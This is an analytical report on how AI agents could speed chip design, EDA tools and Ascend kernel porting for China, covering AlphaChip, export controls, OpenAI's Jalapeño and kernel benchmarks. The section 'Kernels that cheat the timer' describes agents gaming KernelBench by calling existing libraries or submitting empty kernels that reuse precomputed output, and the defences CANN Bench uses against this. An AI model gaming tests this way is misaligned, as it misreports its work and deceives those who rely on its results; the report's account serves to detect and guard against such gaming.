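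These are small gains for an accelerator programme. A clock that runs 2.4 per cent faster adds at most 2.4 per cent to the chip's computing speed, and less if memory is the limit. A ten-percentage-point rise in the Ascend 910B's yield would add far more to the programme's total computing capacity. Commercial EDA software also includes its own tuners, such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, which already reduce engineering work, according to *GenAI for Systems* (2026). The case for using agents in layout therefore rests more on saving engineers' time than on improving chips.

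### The dispute over AlphaChip

The claim that AI can lay out chips better than people predates these agents. In June 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that its method could arrange a chip's macros in under six hours, with results superior or comparable to human layouts in power, performance and area. The method, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through scored trials. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler procedure then positions clusters of small cells around them. The program receives a score only after these steps, based on estimates of wire length, density and congestion. According to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), AlphaChip was the first system to treat macro placement this way, but it uses its trials inefficiently.

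Other researchers soon questioned whether it beat older methods. A second group at Google argued in 2022 that simulated annealing did better. This decades-old technique makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often as it runs. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the *Nature* result and came to a similar view in 2023. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the journal attached a note to the article that September saying its performance claims were in question. A day later the journal withdrew a commentary that had praised the work. The commentary's author, Andrew Kahng, belongs to the San Diego group and also co-wrote the ORFS-agent paper.

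Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training (in which the method first learns from other chips), used far too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated processes. *Nature* published an addendum by the original authors and removed its note. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google said that the journal's investigation had found entirely in its favour, and the chip firm MediaTek announced that it would use AlphaChip. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and one of the main critics, said that none of the major concerns had been addressed.

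The San Diego group then repeated its tests with these objections in mind. It started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, as described in the revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group ran 256 data-collection jobs, up from 26, trained for twice as long as suggested and added 7 nm designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still produced better placements with much less computing. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code behind the original result.

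Google uses AlphaChip to plan blocks in its own accelerators, and *GenAI for Systems* credits it with cutting that work from weeks to hours. Outsiders have not confirmed that it produces better layouts than the alternatives. Whether it does matters little to a recipient, because AlphaChip is not a language model, Google has already published a trained version, and simulated annealing, one of the alternatives, is free to everyone.

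### American controls on EDA software

An agent can run layout software only if the recipient has it. American suppliers have needed a licence to sell to Huawei since 2019, when the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers. In August 2022, Commerce issued a rule that requires a licence to export EDA software for gate-all-around transistors to China and many other countries. Chipmakers adopt these transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, at around 3 nm and below. SMIC's 7 nm process uses an older type called the FinFET, so the rule has little effect on the accelerators Chinese firms make now, but it limits what they could design for a more advanced factory.

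Commerce went much further in late May 2025, when it told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences for EDA sales to China in general. It withdrew the requirement at the start of July as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The 2022 rule and Huawei's listing stayed in place. Chinese designers not on the Entity List could again buy most American EDA software, though not the tools for gate-all-around designs. Commerce has revised its chip rules more than once since then, and the terms for EDA may have changed too.

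The general restriction lasted less than six weeks, but it gave every Chinese design firm a reason to want domestic chip-design software. Until then, mainly Huawei and other blacklisted companies had needed it.

### Huawei's chain of Chinese tools

Huawei has linked chip-design software from several Chinese developers into a working tool chain and tested it on an actual chip project, according to a presentation at its forum in Beijing on 24 November 2026. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that He Qing, chairman of the Hangzhou firm Phlexing, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic EDA tool chain.

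Phlexing has spent several years developing tools with Huawei. Its GloryEX software calculates the resistance and capacitance of each wire on a chip from the wire's shape in the layout, a step called extraction. Both effects slow the signal, so engineers use these figures to work out how long signals take. GloryBolt checks whether the power grid can supply every part of the chip reliably. When many circuits switch at once, the voltage in a distant corner can dip, which slows the gates there and may make them switch too late for the clock.

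Huawei also brought chip designers, factories and packaging companies into the project. TechNode's account does not name the chip or the process node, or compare the tools with American ones, so it is hard to judge how much of the American software the chain could replace. It also gives no sign that language models helped write the tools.

Other Chinese developers are working on software for stacked chips, which Huawei hopes will make up for its lack of advanced lithography. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) describes a verification platform called Argus from Empyrean, a major Chinese EDA firm, and a prototype design tool from Peking University. The analysts in the article still expect Chinese firms to find it very hard to end the dominance of their American rivals.

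### Why sign-off needs a factory

GloryEX and GloryBolt are sign-off tools, used for the last set of checks before tape-out. Sign-off software is the hardest kind of EDA software to replace because it predicts how a physical chip will behave, and ultimately the only way to test the prediction is to make the chip and measure it. By contrast, a developer can measure a placement tool's quality entirely in software, by adding up the length of the wires.

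In extraction, for example, the delay along a wire depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. If both are 10 per cent higher than the tool's estimates, the delay is 21 per cent higher, which can use up the slack on a critical path. Developers can partly check the shortcuts in a fast extraction tool against a slower program that solves the equations for electric fields. But that program needs the true thickness of each metal layer, the width of the wires after etching and the properties of the insulation between them. These values differ between factories and change when a factory adjusts its process, so the factory has to measure them on test chips. The developer then corrects the tool until its predictions match the measurements. Each round usually takes months because advanced wafers take that long to make.

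Factories also certify tools by comparing each tool's results with their own data for a given process node and approving it if the two are close enough. Few design firms would risk the cost of a tape-out on a tool that no factory has approved.

A developer of chip-design software needs the factory's process design kit (PDK) from the start. Factories share PDKs under confidentiality agreements and usually prepare the files for the leading commercial tools, so a newcomer has to persuade the factory to support another format. SMIC has a strong incentive to do this for Chinese tools, but TSMC has much less. A Chinese designer who wanted to use TSMC would probably still need American software.

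### Could coding agents rebuild the tools?

Agents now write a great deal of software, but this does not by itself show that a recipient could use them to rebuild in months the EDA tools that Synopsys and Cadence took decades to develop. The best evidence on this question comes from projects in which agents improved existing open-source tools.

Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, used agents to modify ABC, a widely used logic synthesis program that has more than 1.2 million lines of code in their version. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned the work, and three others rewrote different parts. After each change, the system compiled ABC and ran an equivalence check, which proves mathematically that the circuit still computes the same function after synthesis. It then measured the speed and size of the resulting circuits on a cluster of 87 machines. Each cycle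 took two to three hours and cost $60 to $80 in model usage, and the whole project cost about $2,400.

The agents improved the combined measure of area and delay by 8.3 per cent over their starting point, which was already about 17 per cent better than plain ABC because Yu and Ren had first added the results of earlier research by people. The agents were good at adjusting thresholds and refining methods that ABC already contained. They failed more often when they tried entirely new algorithms, producing crashes or subtle errors that they could not fix. Yu and Ren credit the result to decades of open-source work by others and say that agents currently perform well only with enough expert guidance.

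*Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (Ghose, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for layout. The system wrote its own documentation for OpenROAD, drew ideas from published research, edited the source code and tested the result on standard designs. One change shortened the wires by up to 6 per cent, though it lengthened them on 2 of the 12 designs compared. Another cut the clock period by 1.4 to 10.0 per cent on four larger designs. A third cut power by 1.9 to 19.4 per cent but slowed every design. In the worst case, power fell by 1.9 per cent while the clock period grew by 9.8 per cent. *From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration* (2026) reports that other researchers have had agents adapt the code for routing and placement.

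All these agents began with mature source code that anyone can download, whereas the code of the leading commercial tools is secret. They also had fast, trustworthy tests. An equivalence check showed within hours whether a change by Yu and Ren's agents was safe, much as the reference simulator did for the agent that designed a processor. No such test exists for a sign-off tool on a new process until the factory has made and measured its test chips. The OpenROAD experiments used only public design kits, some of them for processes that no factory runs. Earlier research found reasonable agreement between OpenROAD's timing and power figures and those of commercial tools, but a firm about to pay for a tape-out would want a closer match.

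Coding agents could therefore help China most with synthesis, placement, routing and connecting one tool to another. They could also write much of the code for a sign-off tool, so calibration could begin sooner, though it would take just as long. This work probably does not need a frontier model. Yu and Ren used Sonnet 4.5, and Kimi K2.5 almost matched Sonnet 4.5's successor at tuning layouts, so a Chinese team could probably run a similar project on open weights.

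Russia and Iran could download the same open-source tools, but neither has an advanced domestic factory to calibrate them against. Their developers could realistically target older process nodes, which have simpler design rules but can't produce a modern accelerator. India and the Gulf states can license the American tools, so they have little reason to rebuild them.

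## How much time faster design saves in a chip programme

Agents can save engineers' time on RTL and layout, but a state gets its accelerators sooner only if that work was holding up the schedule. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI designed with the American chip firm Broadcom, with some help from OpenAI's models.

### Nine months, counted from the first RTL

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an inference-only chip, on 24 June 2026. Its main die is about 840 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. OpenAI (2026) reported that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believed this was the fastest development of any custom chip of its class. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for such an accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom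 and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives a similar range as typical for a custom chip designed from scratch.

The two figures have different starting points. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI had the architectural concept in late 2024 but counts its nine months from the first RTL. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had been designing the chip with Broadcom for about 18 months, which puts the start in spring 2024.

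The usual 18 to 24 months is counted from the concept. Counted the same way, Jalapeño took roughly a year, or up to 19 months by Altman's account. If it took a year, OpenAI saved between six months and a year, but 19 months would be about as quick as a fast conventional project.

### What the models contributed

OpenAI and Broadcom give three causes for the speed: close joint development of hardware and software, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and OpenAI's models, which accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". They don't say how much each contributed. Nobody designed the same chip without the models, so there is no other schedule to compare this one with.

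The schedule has other possible explanations. Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, as Tom's Hardware points out. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. AI accelerators are also simpler than many other large chips in one respect, because they repeat the same arithmetic units many times. OpenAI sells the models, so it has a commercial reason to credit them.

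The most specific account comes from a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released on 13 October 2025, about a month before tape-out. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the models had helped bring the schedule forward and had greatly reduced the area of components that people had already optimised. He did not think any of these optimisations were beyond human designers. When OpenAI's experts looked at one afterwards, they usually found it already on their list, among some 20 things "that would have taken them another month to get to".

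Brockman gave no other figure for the time saved, and even that month may not have brought the tape-out forward. The team was approaching a deadline with Broadcom and chose to let the models continue until time ran out rather than study their optimisations. Without the models, the engineers might have met the same deadline with a slightly worse chip.

According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI later credited AI with reducing the area of the matrix engines by 10 per cent and another group of arithmetic units by 8 per cent. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI says this work let it fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

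Agents also did much of the routine checking. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, described running hundreds of them overnight on verification, timing closure and area, with models reading the logs, finding faults and adjusting the tools' settings. ServeTheHome reports that the team could make major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, after which engineers normally accept only bug fixes. Quick checks therefore gave OpenAI more time to adapt the chip to its newest models, which is valuable even if the tape-out date stays the same.

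### What OpenAI could get from other companies

Brockman also said that OpenAI could not have started building its own chips from scratch without Broadcom. Broadcom handled the physical implementation and supplied the networking chips, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* confirms that TSMC makes the processor on its 3 nm process. The package uses HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

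Ready-made circuits save time as well. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL in most large modern chips is new custom logic. The rest consists of blocks that the firm has used before or licenses from others, such as memory controllers and fast links between chips. A licensed block comes largely verified. A firm that cannot get a licence has to design and verify the block itself, so its agents start with more work than OpenAI's did.

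Huawei's engineers have already taken several Ascend chips to production, so the company could do much of Broadcom's part itself. It cannot replace TSMC, because US export rules bar TSMC from making such chips for it, and SMIC's 7 nm process puts fewer transistors on a die of the same size. A Huawei design finished in nine months would still be made on that 7 nm process. Firms in Russia and Iran have neither the implementation experience nor a comparable factory. A Gulf state with the necessary licences could hire Broadcom and book capacity at TSMC, as OpenAI did, so it would have a better chance of repeating the project than any sanctioned state.

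Futurum expects that the schedule would have been longer, closer to the industry norm, without Broadcom's established platform or OpenAI's knowledge of its own workloads and private agent software. Access to a frontier model would not give a recipient any of these, though the recipient could build its own agent software.

### The formula for a partial speed-up

Nvidia offers an extreme example of a faster design task. When it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, which used to take eight engineers about ten months. NB-Cell, a program that learns by trial and error and is not a language model, now does this overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. This saves about 80 months of engineers' time, but the chip arrives ten months sooner only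 if everything else had to wait for the library. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says verification is the "long pole" in the schedule, meaning the task that determines how long the whole project takes.

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors, describes the effect of speeding up part of a job. If a job takes time T, and a share p of it becomes s times faster, then:

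new time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip takes 24 months to reach tape-out and another nine months for manufacture and ramp-up. If agents make 60 per cent of the work before tape-out four times faster, that part shrinks from 14.4 months to 3.6. The other 40 per cent still takes 9.6 months, so tape-out comes after 13.2 months. The total falls from 33 months to about 22, a cut of about a third.

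| Speed-up of the 60 per cent | Months to tape-out | Months in total | Cut in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 33.0 | – |
| 2 times | 16.8 | 25.8 | 22% |
| 4 times | 13.2 | 22.2 | 33% |
| 10 times | 11.0 | 20.0 | 39% |
| Unlimited | 9.6 | 18.6 | 44% |

Even agents that did their part instantly would save only 3.6 months more than agents that did it four times faster. To save more, agents would have to take on a larger share of the work. If verification took half of the 24 months and agents could speed up only the other half, reaching tape-out would still take at least 12 months.

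The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, steps overlap. For example, programmers write firmware on emulators while other engineers do the layout. The real saving may therefore be smaller.

### Masks, factory time and repeat tape-outs

After tape-out, the factory first has to make the costly masks. Wong and colleagues write that the first chips typically come back 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, but they also say wafer fabrication takes three to four months on a normal production schedule. A customer can save several weeks by paying for priority treatment, known as a hot lot. Giving designers a better AI model does not shorten the thousands of processing steps.

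Engineers then test the first chips for faults and use firmware to work around some of them. Reliability tests, which run chips hotter than normal to expose early failures, typically take another 72 to 168 hours.

The first version of a chip, called A0, rarely goes into production. A small revision, A1, usually changes only some of the metal wiring and needs few new masks. Engineers can test such a fix beforehand by rewiring a finished chip with an ion beam. A major revision, B0, repeats design, verification and layout and usually needs a complete new set of masks. Either revision delays volume production by months.

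Jalapeño also needed a second version. Shan and colleagues report that this version, B0, was already in production by August 2026, with about 25 per cent better performance per watt. OpenAI planned to deploy its first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues do not expect most of the planned output until the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out. If the example above used 25 months for manufacture and ramp-up instead of nine, the same agents would cut the total from 49 months to about 38, or by 22 per cent.

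Repeat tape-outs can matter as much as design speed. If each one adds six months, one extra repeat caused by rushed or poorly checked work would cut the saving in the original example from 10.8 months to 4.8. Avoiding one repeat through better verification would raise the saving to 16.8 months. Siemens' survey found that first silicon is seldom good enough for production, so there is plenty of room to improve. Delays before tape-out are also common. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that 75 per cent of projects run behind schedule.

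### The cost of a design

Published estimates of design cost mostly come from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives IBS's upper estimates as $217 million for a 7 nm chip, $416 million at 5 nm and $590 million at 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives IBS's estimate for a fairly large 2 nm chip as $725 million.

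These figures are probably too high for many projects. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* points out that IBS estimated the cost of a 16 or 14 nm chip at about $310 million in 2014 but only $106 million in 2018. It suggests that a 5 nm chip, which IBS put at $542 million in 2018, may cost about $280 million, and that a 7 nm chip may cost about $160 million. The networking-chip startup Innovium built its first chip with $150 million. Real projects cost less partly because every design team builds on existing work.

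Models could save a good deal of this money. In the 2 nm estimate, software costs $314 million and verification $154 million, together about 65 per cent of the total. Halving both would save $234 million, or nearly a third of the total. For China, which can afford several accelerator projects at once, freeing engineers for other work is probably worth more than the money saved. In a smaller programme, the savings could pay for a second attempt if the first chip fails.

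### Earlier chips, more frequent chips and more chips

Getting one chip design earlier is a one-off gain. Suppose a factory makes a fixed number of accelerators a month, and each chip of a new design does 1.5 times the work of its predecessor. If the new design arrives 10.8 months sooner, the factory makes the better chip instead of the old one for those 10.8 months. The extra computing power equals 5.4 months of the old chip's output. After that, monthly output is the same as it would have been.

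Shortening each chip generation brings larger gains over time because the improvements multiply. If each generation takes 33 months and is 1.5 times better than the last, two generations in five and a half years make the chips 2.25 times better. At 22 months each, three generations fit in the same period and make the chips about 3.4 times better.

That calculation assumes that each project starts when the last one ends, but chip firms overlap their projects. OpenAI was well into developing its second generation, and had begun to define a third, before it deployed the first. When projects overlap, the interval between chips depends mainly on how many the firm can staff, and agents shorten it by letting the same engineers run more projects. The assumption of equal improvements is also optimistic for a sanctioned state. Much of the gain between generations normally comes from a newer process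 and faster memory, and a firm that stays at 7 nm has to make up that gain through design alone.

Wafers and memory are the main limits on how many accelerators the factory can make, and finishing a chip earlier or releasing successors faster doesn't supply more of either. Design can raise the number a little by shrinking the die. If matrix engines filled 40 per cent of a die, for example, making them 10 per cent smaller would shrink the whole die by 4 per cent and yield about 4 per cent more dies from each wafer. OpenAI instead used the space it saved to put more computing power on each chip. It had working samples by June 2026, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, it expected only a limited number of systems that year.

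## Kernels, compilers and moving software to domestic chips

Better software can improve the performance of accelerators that a country already has, without a tape-out or a factory slot. Agents can test this work quickly by running a kernel on a real chip, checking its numerical output and timing it. Chinese researchers published many results from such work on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026.

### Rated speed and real speed

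An accelerator's rated speed is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle, but the units often wait for data. A hypothetical chip that can do 400 trillion operations a second, with memory that delivers 2 trillion bytes a second, must do 200 operations per byte moved to reach its rated speed. Multiplying large matrices can reach this ratio because it uses each number in many multiplications. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers moves six bytes per addition (four in and two out), which limits the chip to about 0.33 trillion additions a second, less than a thousandth of its rated speed.

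Good kernels move less data to and from memory. Suppose a model adds two lists of two-byte numbers and then applies a function to each sum. Two kernels move ten bytes per result, because the first writes the sum to memory and the second reads it back. A "fused" kernel keeps the sum on the chip and moves six bytes. Compilers find some of these savings automatically, and engineers write kernels by hand for many of the rest.

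Data movement is the usual bottleneck on Ascend. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's benchmark for AI-written kernels, calculates the fastest possible time for 1,060 test cases on the Ascend 910B2. Data movement set the limit in 63 per cent of them, and matrix arithmetic in only 11 per cent.

Chips also lose time waiting for one another. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes training a model with 505 billion parameters on 384 Ascend 910C cards at 19.1 per cent of their rated speed, a share called utilisation. Computing took 65.1 per cent of each training step, and most of the rest went on communication between chips. Even while computing, the chips therefore ran at only about 29 per cent of their rated speed.

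### Why buyers stay with CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and programmers have been writing and tuning kernels for it since. Developers of new models usually make them work on Nvidia chips first. Buyers of other chips have to wait for someone to adapt the software, or pay engineers to do it.

The delay can be a serious problem even for a large American chipmaker. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, it ran badly on AMD's accelerators. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers had improved the software enough by day 26 to run the model more than 100 times faster on the same chips.

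*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an analyst who says that most software for running large models was tuned to Nvidia's CUDA, and that adapting it to Huawei's Ascend chips took a long time and was slow to bring benefits.

### CANN and the work of porting a model

Huawei's CANN connects AI frameworks such as PyTorch, in which researchers write their models, to Ascend chips. It contains ready-made kernels, a programming language called AscendC for writing new ones, and tools that measure how long each part of a program takes to run.

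A CUDA programmer mainly describes what one thread does, and the chip runs thousands of threads, switching between them when some are waiting for data. An AscendC programmer has to plan the data movement explicitly. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program cuts the input into tiles that fit in a small on-chip buffer, copies in each tile, computes on it and copies out the result. Queues pass tiles between these stages, so the next tile can arrive while the chip is working on the current one. The buffer accepts only certain sizes and alignments, and a small mistake can stop the kernel from compiling or make it read the wrong memory.

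To port a model, engineers first run it through a plug-in that sends PyTorch's operations to CANN. Operations that CANN lacks or runs slowly need new kernels. Gao and colleagues note that each new family of models brings new variants of attention and data routing, often in several number formats, and that engineers cannot write kernels by hand fast enough to keep up. Engineers then check that the results match those on the original hardware to within rounding error, spread the model over many chips and adapt the software that serves it to users.

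vLLM's *Release note* for the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, gives an idea of the work. One release repaired a feature that merges computing with communication, fixed a bug in load balancing and made DeepSeek's models faster. The project now uses agents for some of this. Notes in the vLLM repository for Ascend describe an agent that follows changes in the main program, adapts the Ascend code and diagnoses failed tests, and one update added instructions for using Claude.

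### How an agent writes a kernel

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CANNBot-CAKE*, describe Huawei's own agent system, CAKE. It starts from a description of the operation or an existing kernel and works in these steps:

1. Write a precise specification and a slow but simple reference version in PyTorch.
2. Write a candidate, consisting of a program on the host computer that divides up the data and a kernel on the accelerator that processes it.
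3. Compile the candidate and install it as a CANN package.
4. Run it on test inputs and compare the results with the reference.
5. Time it on the chip and identify the bottleneck.
6. Revise the candidate and repeat.

The correctness test has to allow for rounding. For ordinary 16-bit numbers, CANN Bench normally requires the average error against a 64-bit calculation to be below about 0.1 per cent and the largest error to be below about 1 per cent. The test inputs include infinities and zeros, and some have awkward lengths, such as prime numbers.

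For speed, the benchmark compares the candidate's time C with the time B of an existing kernel and the hardware limit L:

speed score = (B − L) / [(C − L) + (B − L)]

If the existing kernel takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 40, a candidate that takes 70 scores 60/90, or 0.67. Matching the existing kernel scores 0.5, and reaching the limit scores 1. Speed counts for 50 of the 100 total points, and compiling and correctness for the other 50, so a correct kernel that is as fast as the existing one gets 75.

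Pan and colleagues followed one kernel through 20 rounds. The kernel performs an operation from a recent DeepSeek design, and the benchmark had no optimised kernel for that operation. The agent's first working version took a total of 1,452 microseconds over 20 test cases. In round 2, measurements showed that the fixed overhead of issuing each vector instruction took longer than the arithmetic, so the agent tried to issue fewer instructions. In round 3, it changed the order of processing so that the kernel needed to keep fewer rows of data on the chip. Later versions loaded data during computation, and in round 19 the agent combined two sets of weights in advance, which removed one multiplication per row.

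The total fell to 776 microseconds after 36 variants and 1,037 language model calls. The kernel still took, on average, 12.6 times as long as a theoretical minimum that assumes everything overlaps perfectly. It also failed 12 of the 20 official tests at first, because the grading chip had 40 vector cores instead of 48, and on that chip the host program and the kernel used different layouts for the on-chip buffer. The last round fixed this.

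### Kernels that cheat the timer

An agent that searches for a better score may find one without writing a better kernel. Gao and colleagues cite two tricks found in KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 CUDA tasks. Some submissions called Nvidia's matrix library and left the new kernel unused. Others contained a kernel that did nothing. The test program had already computed the right answer with the reference version, and it reused the same memory for the empty kernel's output. The checker therefore found the correct answer there, and the timer recorded almost no time.

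CANN Bench has several defences against this. It forbids submissions from calling existing kernels for the same operation, moving the work to the host processor, storing answers or altering the timer. Each operator runs in a fresh process, and 80 of its 100 test cases are secret. A kernel earns no credit for speed unless the benchmark can trace the measured work to it, and any result faster than the hardware limit triggers a review. An optional second trial changes the inputs slightly to catch stored answers, but the standard leaderboard does not include it.

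Speed-ups reported on benchmarks without such checks are less trustworthy. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey by Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), points out that kernels written without any attempt to cheat can also pass with errors that the tests do not cover.

### Making up for thin documentation

Like EDA scripts, AscendC is scarce in public code. In evaluations that Pan and colleagues cite, models given one attempt wrote correct CUDA kernels 44.2 to 52.6 per cent of the time, but correct AscendC kernels at most 2.1 per cent of the time.

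Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCANN*, found that compiler error messages were little use to models that did not know how the chip works. They gave DeepSeek's V4 models a short guide covering the chip's structure, its memory limits, formulas for tiling, the available functions and some complete kernels. The prompt had only about 800 tokens at the start of a task. With the guide, the models could use the error messages to correct their code. The guide raised success on simple element-by-element operations, but not on all operations. The system succeeded in 56 per cent of trials on a fused operation and never on one that adds a list of numbers to every row of a table.

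Wen and colleagues had the model write in a simpler intermediate language that hides details such as memory alignment. Further model calls then translated the program into AscendC, one aspect at a time. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) presents an agent for kernels that compile but give wrong numbers. The agent examines the errors, edits the kernel and tests it again. Huawei's CAKE also keeps a shared store of lessons from earlier runs, such as what a compiler error meant and how an agent fixed it.

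The table shows results on Ascend chips. Those for EvoKernel and AscendOptimizer, two other research systems, are as Gao and colleagues report them.

| System | Help for the model | Tasks | Correct kernels | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AscendCraft | Intermediate language and expert examples | Seven types of operation | 90.4%, against under 5% for direct AscendC | 46.2% at least as fast as PyTorch |
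| AgenticCANN | Short programming guide | 54 operations | On simple operations, 86%, against 57% without the guide | 0.98 to 2.71 times the baseline on five operations |
| EvoKernel | Memory of earlier attempts | Ascend version of KernelBench | 83%, up from 11% | – |
| AscendOptimizer | Correct kernel to start from | 127 operations | – | 1.19 times the original |
| CAKE | Guides, stored lessons and profiling | 53 operations, 4,240 hidden cases | 98.28% of cases | 1.33 times the baseline |

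CAKE's result is the strongest, but Huawei developed both the agent and the benchmark. The figures combine the best result for each operation, so they do not show how often an attempt succeeds. Only 38 of the 53 operations passed every hidden case. The overall score of 78.63 out of 100 is only slightly above the 75 given to a correct kernel that matches the existing one.

As with layout scripts, expert documentation can matter more than the choice of model. Qiu and colleagues got their results with Chinese models. Pan and colleagues identify the model in one experiment only as "FrontierModel-A", so CAKE does little to show whether Huawei needs an American model. Huawei can supply manuals, tested kernels and chips to run them on, which a newcomer would first have to produce.

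### From 30 to 45 per cent utilisation

The compute that users get from a stock of chips is:

usable compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation

Suppose a country has 100,000 identical accelerators that run at 30 per cent of their rated speed. They do the work of 30,000 chips running at full speed. If better kernels and communication software raise utilisation to 45 per cent, they do the work of 45,000. This has the same effect as adding 50,000 chips at the old utilisation, but needs no new wafers or memory.

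Software may therefore be the quickest way to turn model access into usable compute. An improved kernel can go onto every installed chip as soon as it passes its tests, whereas a new chip design takes months to manufacture. AMD's gain of more than 100 times took less than four weeks, though it started from software that barely worked.

The gain comes only once per chip. Accelerators made later also benefit, so each new batch is worth half as much again as it would otherwise have been. But a second gain of the same size would need 67.5 per cent utilisation, and a third would need more than 100. Some of the work also has to be repeated for new hardware such as the Ascend 950, which has a new way of programming its vector units that older kernels do not use.

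Faster kernels alone may not be enough to reach 45 per cent utilisation. In the *HyperParallel-FSDP* run, computing took 65.1 per cent of the step time. If every kernel became 1.5 times faster and nothing else changed, computing would shrink to 43.4 per cent of the original step time and the other 34.9 per cent would remain. Utilisation would rise from 19.1 to 24.4 per cent, a gain of 28 per cent instead of 50. Average speed-ups in benchmarks can also mislead, because they count every operation equally, while a few heavy operations, which engineers have usually tuned already, take most of the time in a real model.

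### Chinese models on Chinese chips in 2026

Running a finished model (inference) is easier than training one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training. That month, a Shenzhen team that included Huawei post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less compute than the original training (pretraining). *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) puts the cluster at 1,000 chips. *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, reports utilisation above 30 per cent and a 14 per cent gain in the efficiency of key training kernels. The figures come from the Shenzhen government.

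*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that other laboratories were moving earlier phases of training onto domestic chips. By November, China Telecom had pretrained Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips using Huawei's MindSpore framework, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the chip. Laboratories can therefore adapt the model to the hardware as well as write better kernels.

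Domestic chips now serve models on a large scale too. In October the speech and AI company iFlytek released a 293-billion-parameter model that runs on a domestic cluster of 10,000 cards, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The first token of an answer typically came after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek had already stored the results for most of the input, so the chips had to process only the remainder.

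DeepSeek's revenue figures allow a rough comparison between Ascend cards and other chips. Chu reports that each Ascend card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, reports that DeepSeek's October figure was $38 per GPU per hour, also at off-peak prices, so an Ascend card earned a little under half as much. This is only a loose guide to the chips' relative speed, because the customers' requests and the software may have changed between the two dates. Riley also notes that two features that make a model's output exactly repeatable worked only on Nvidia chips.

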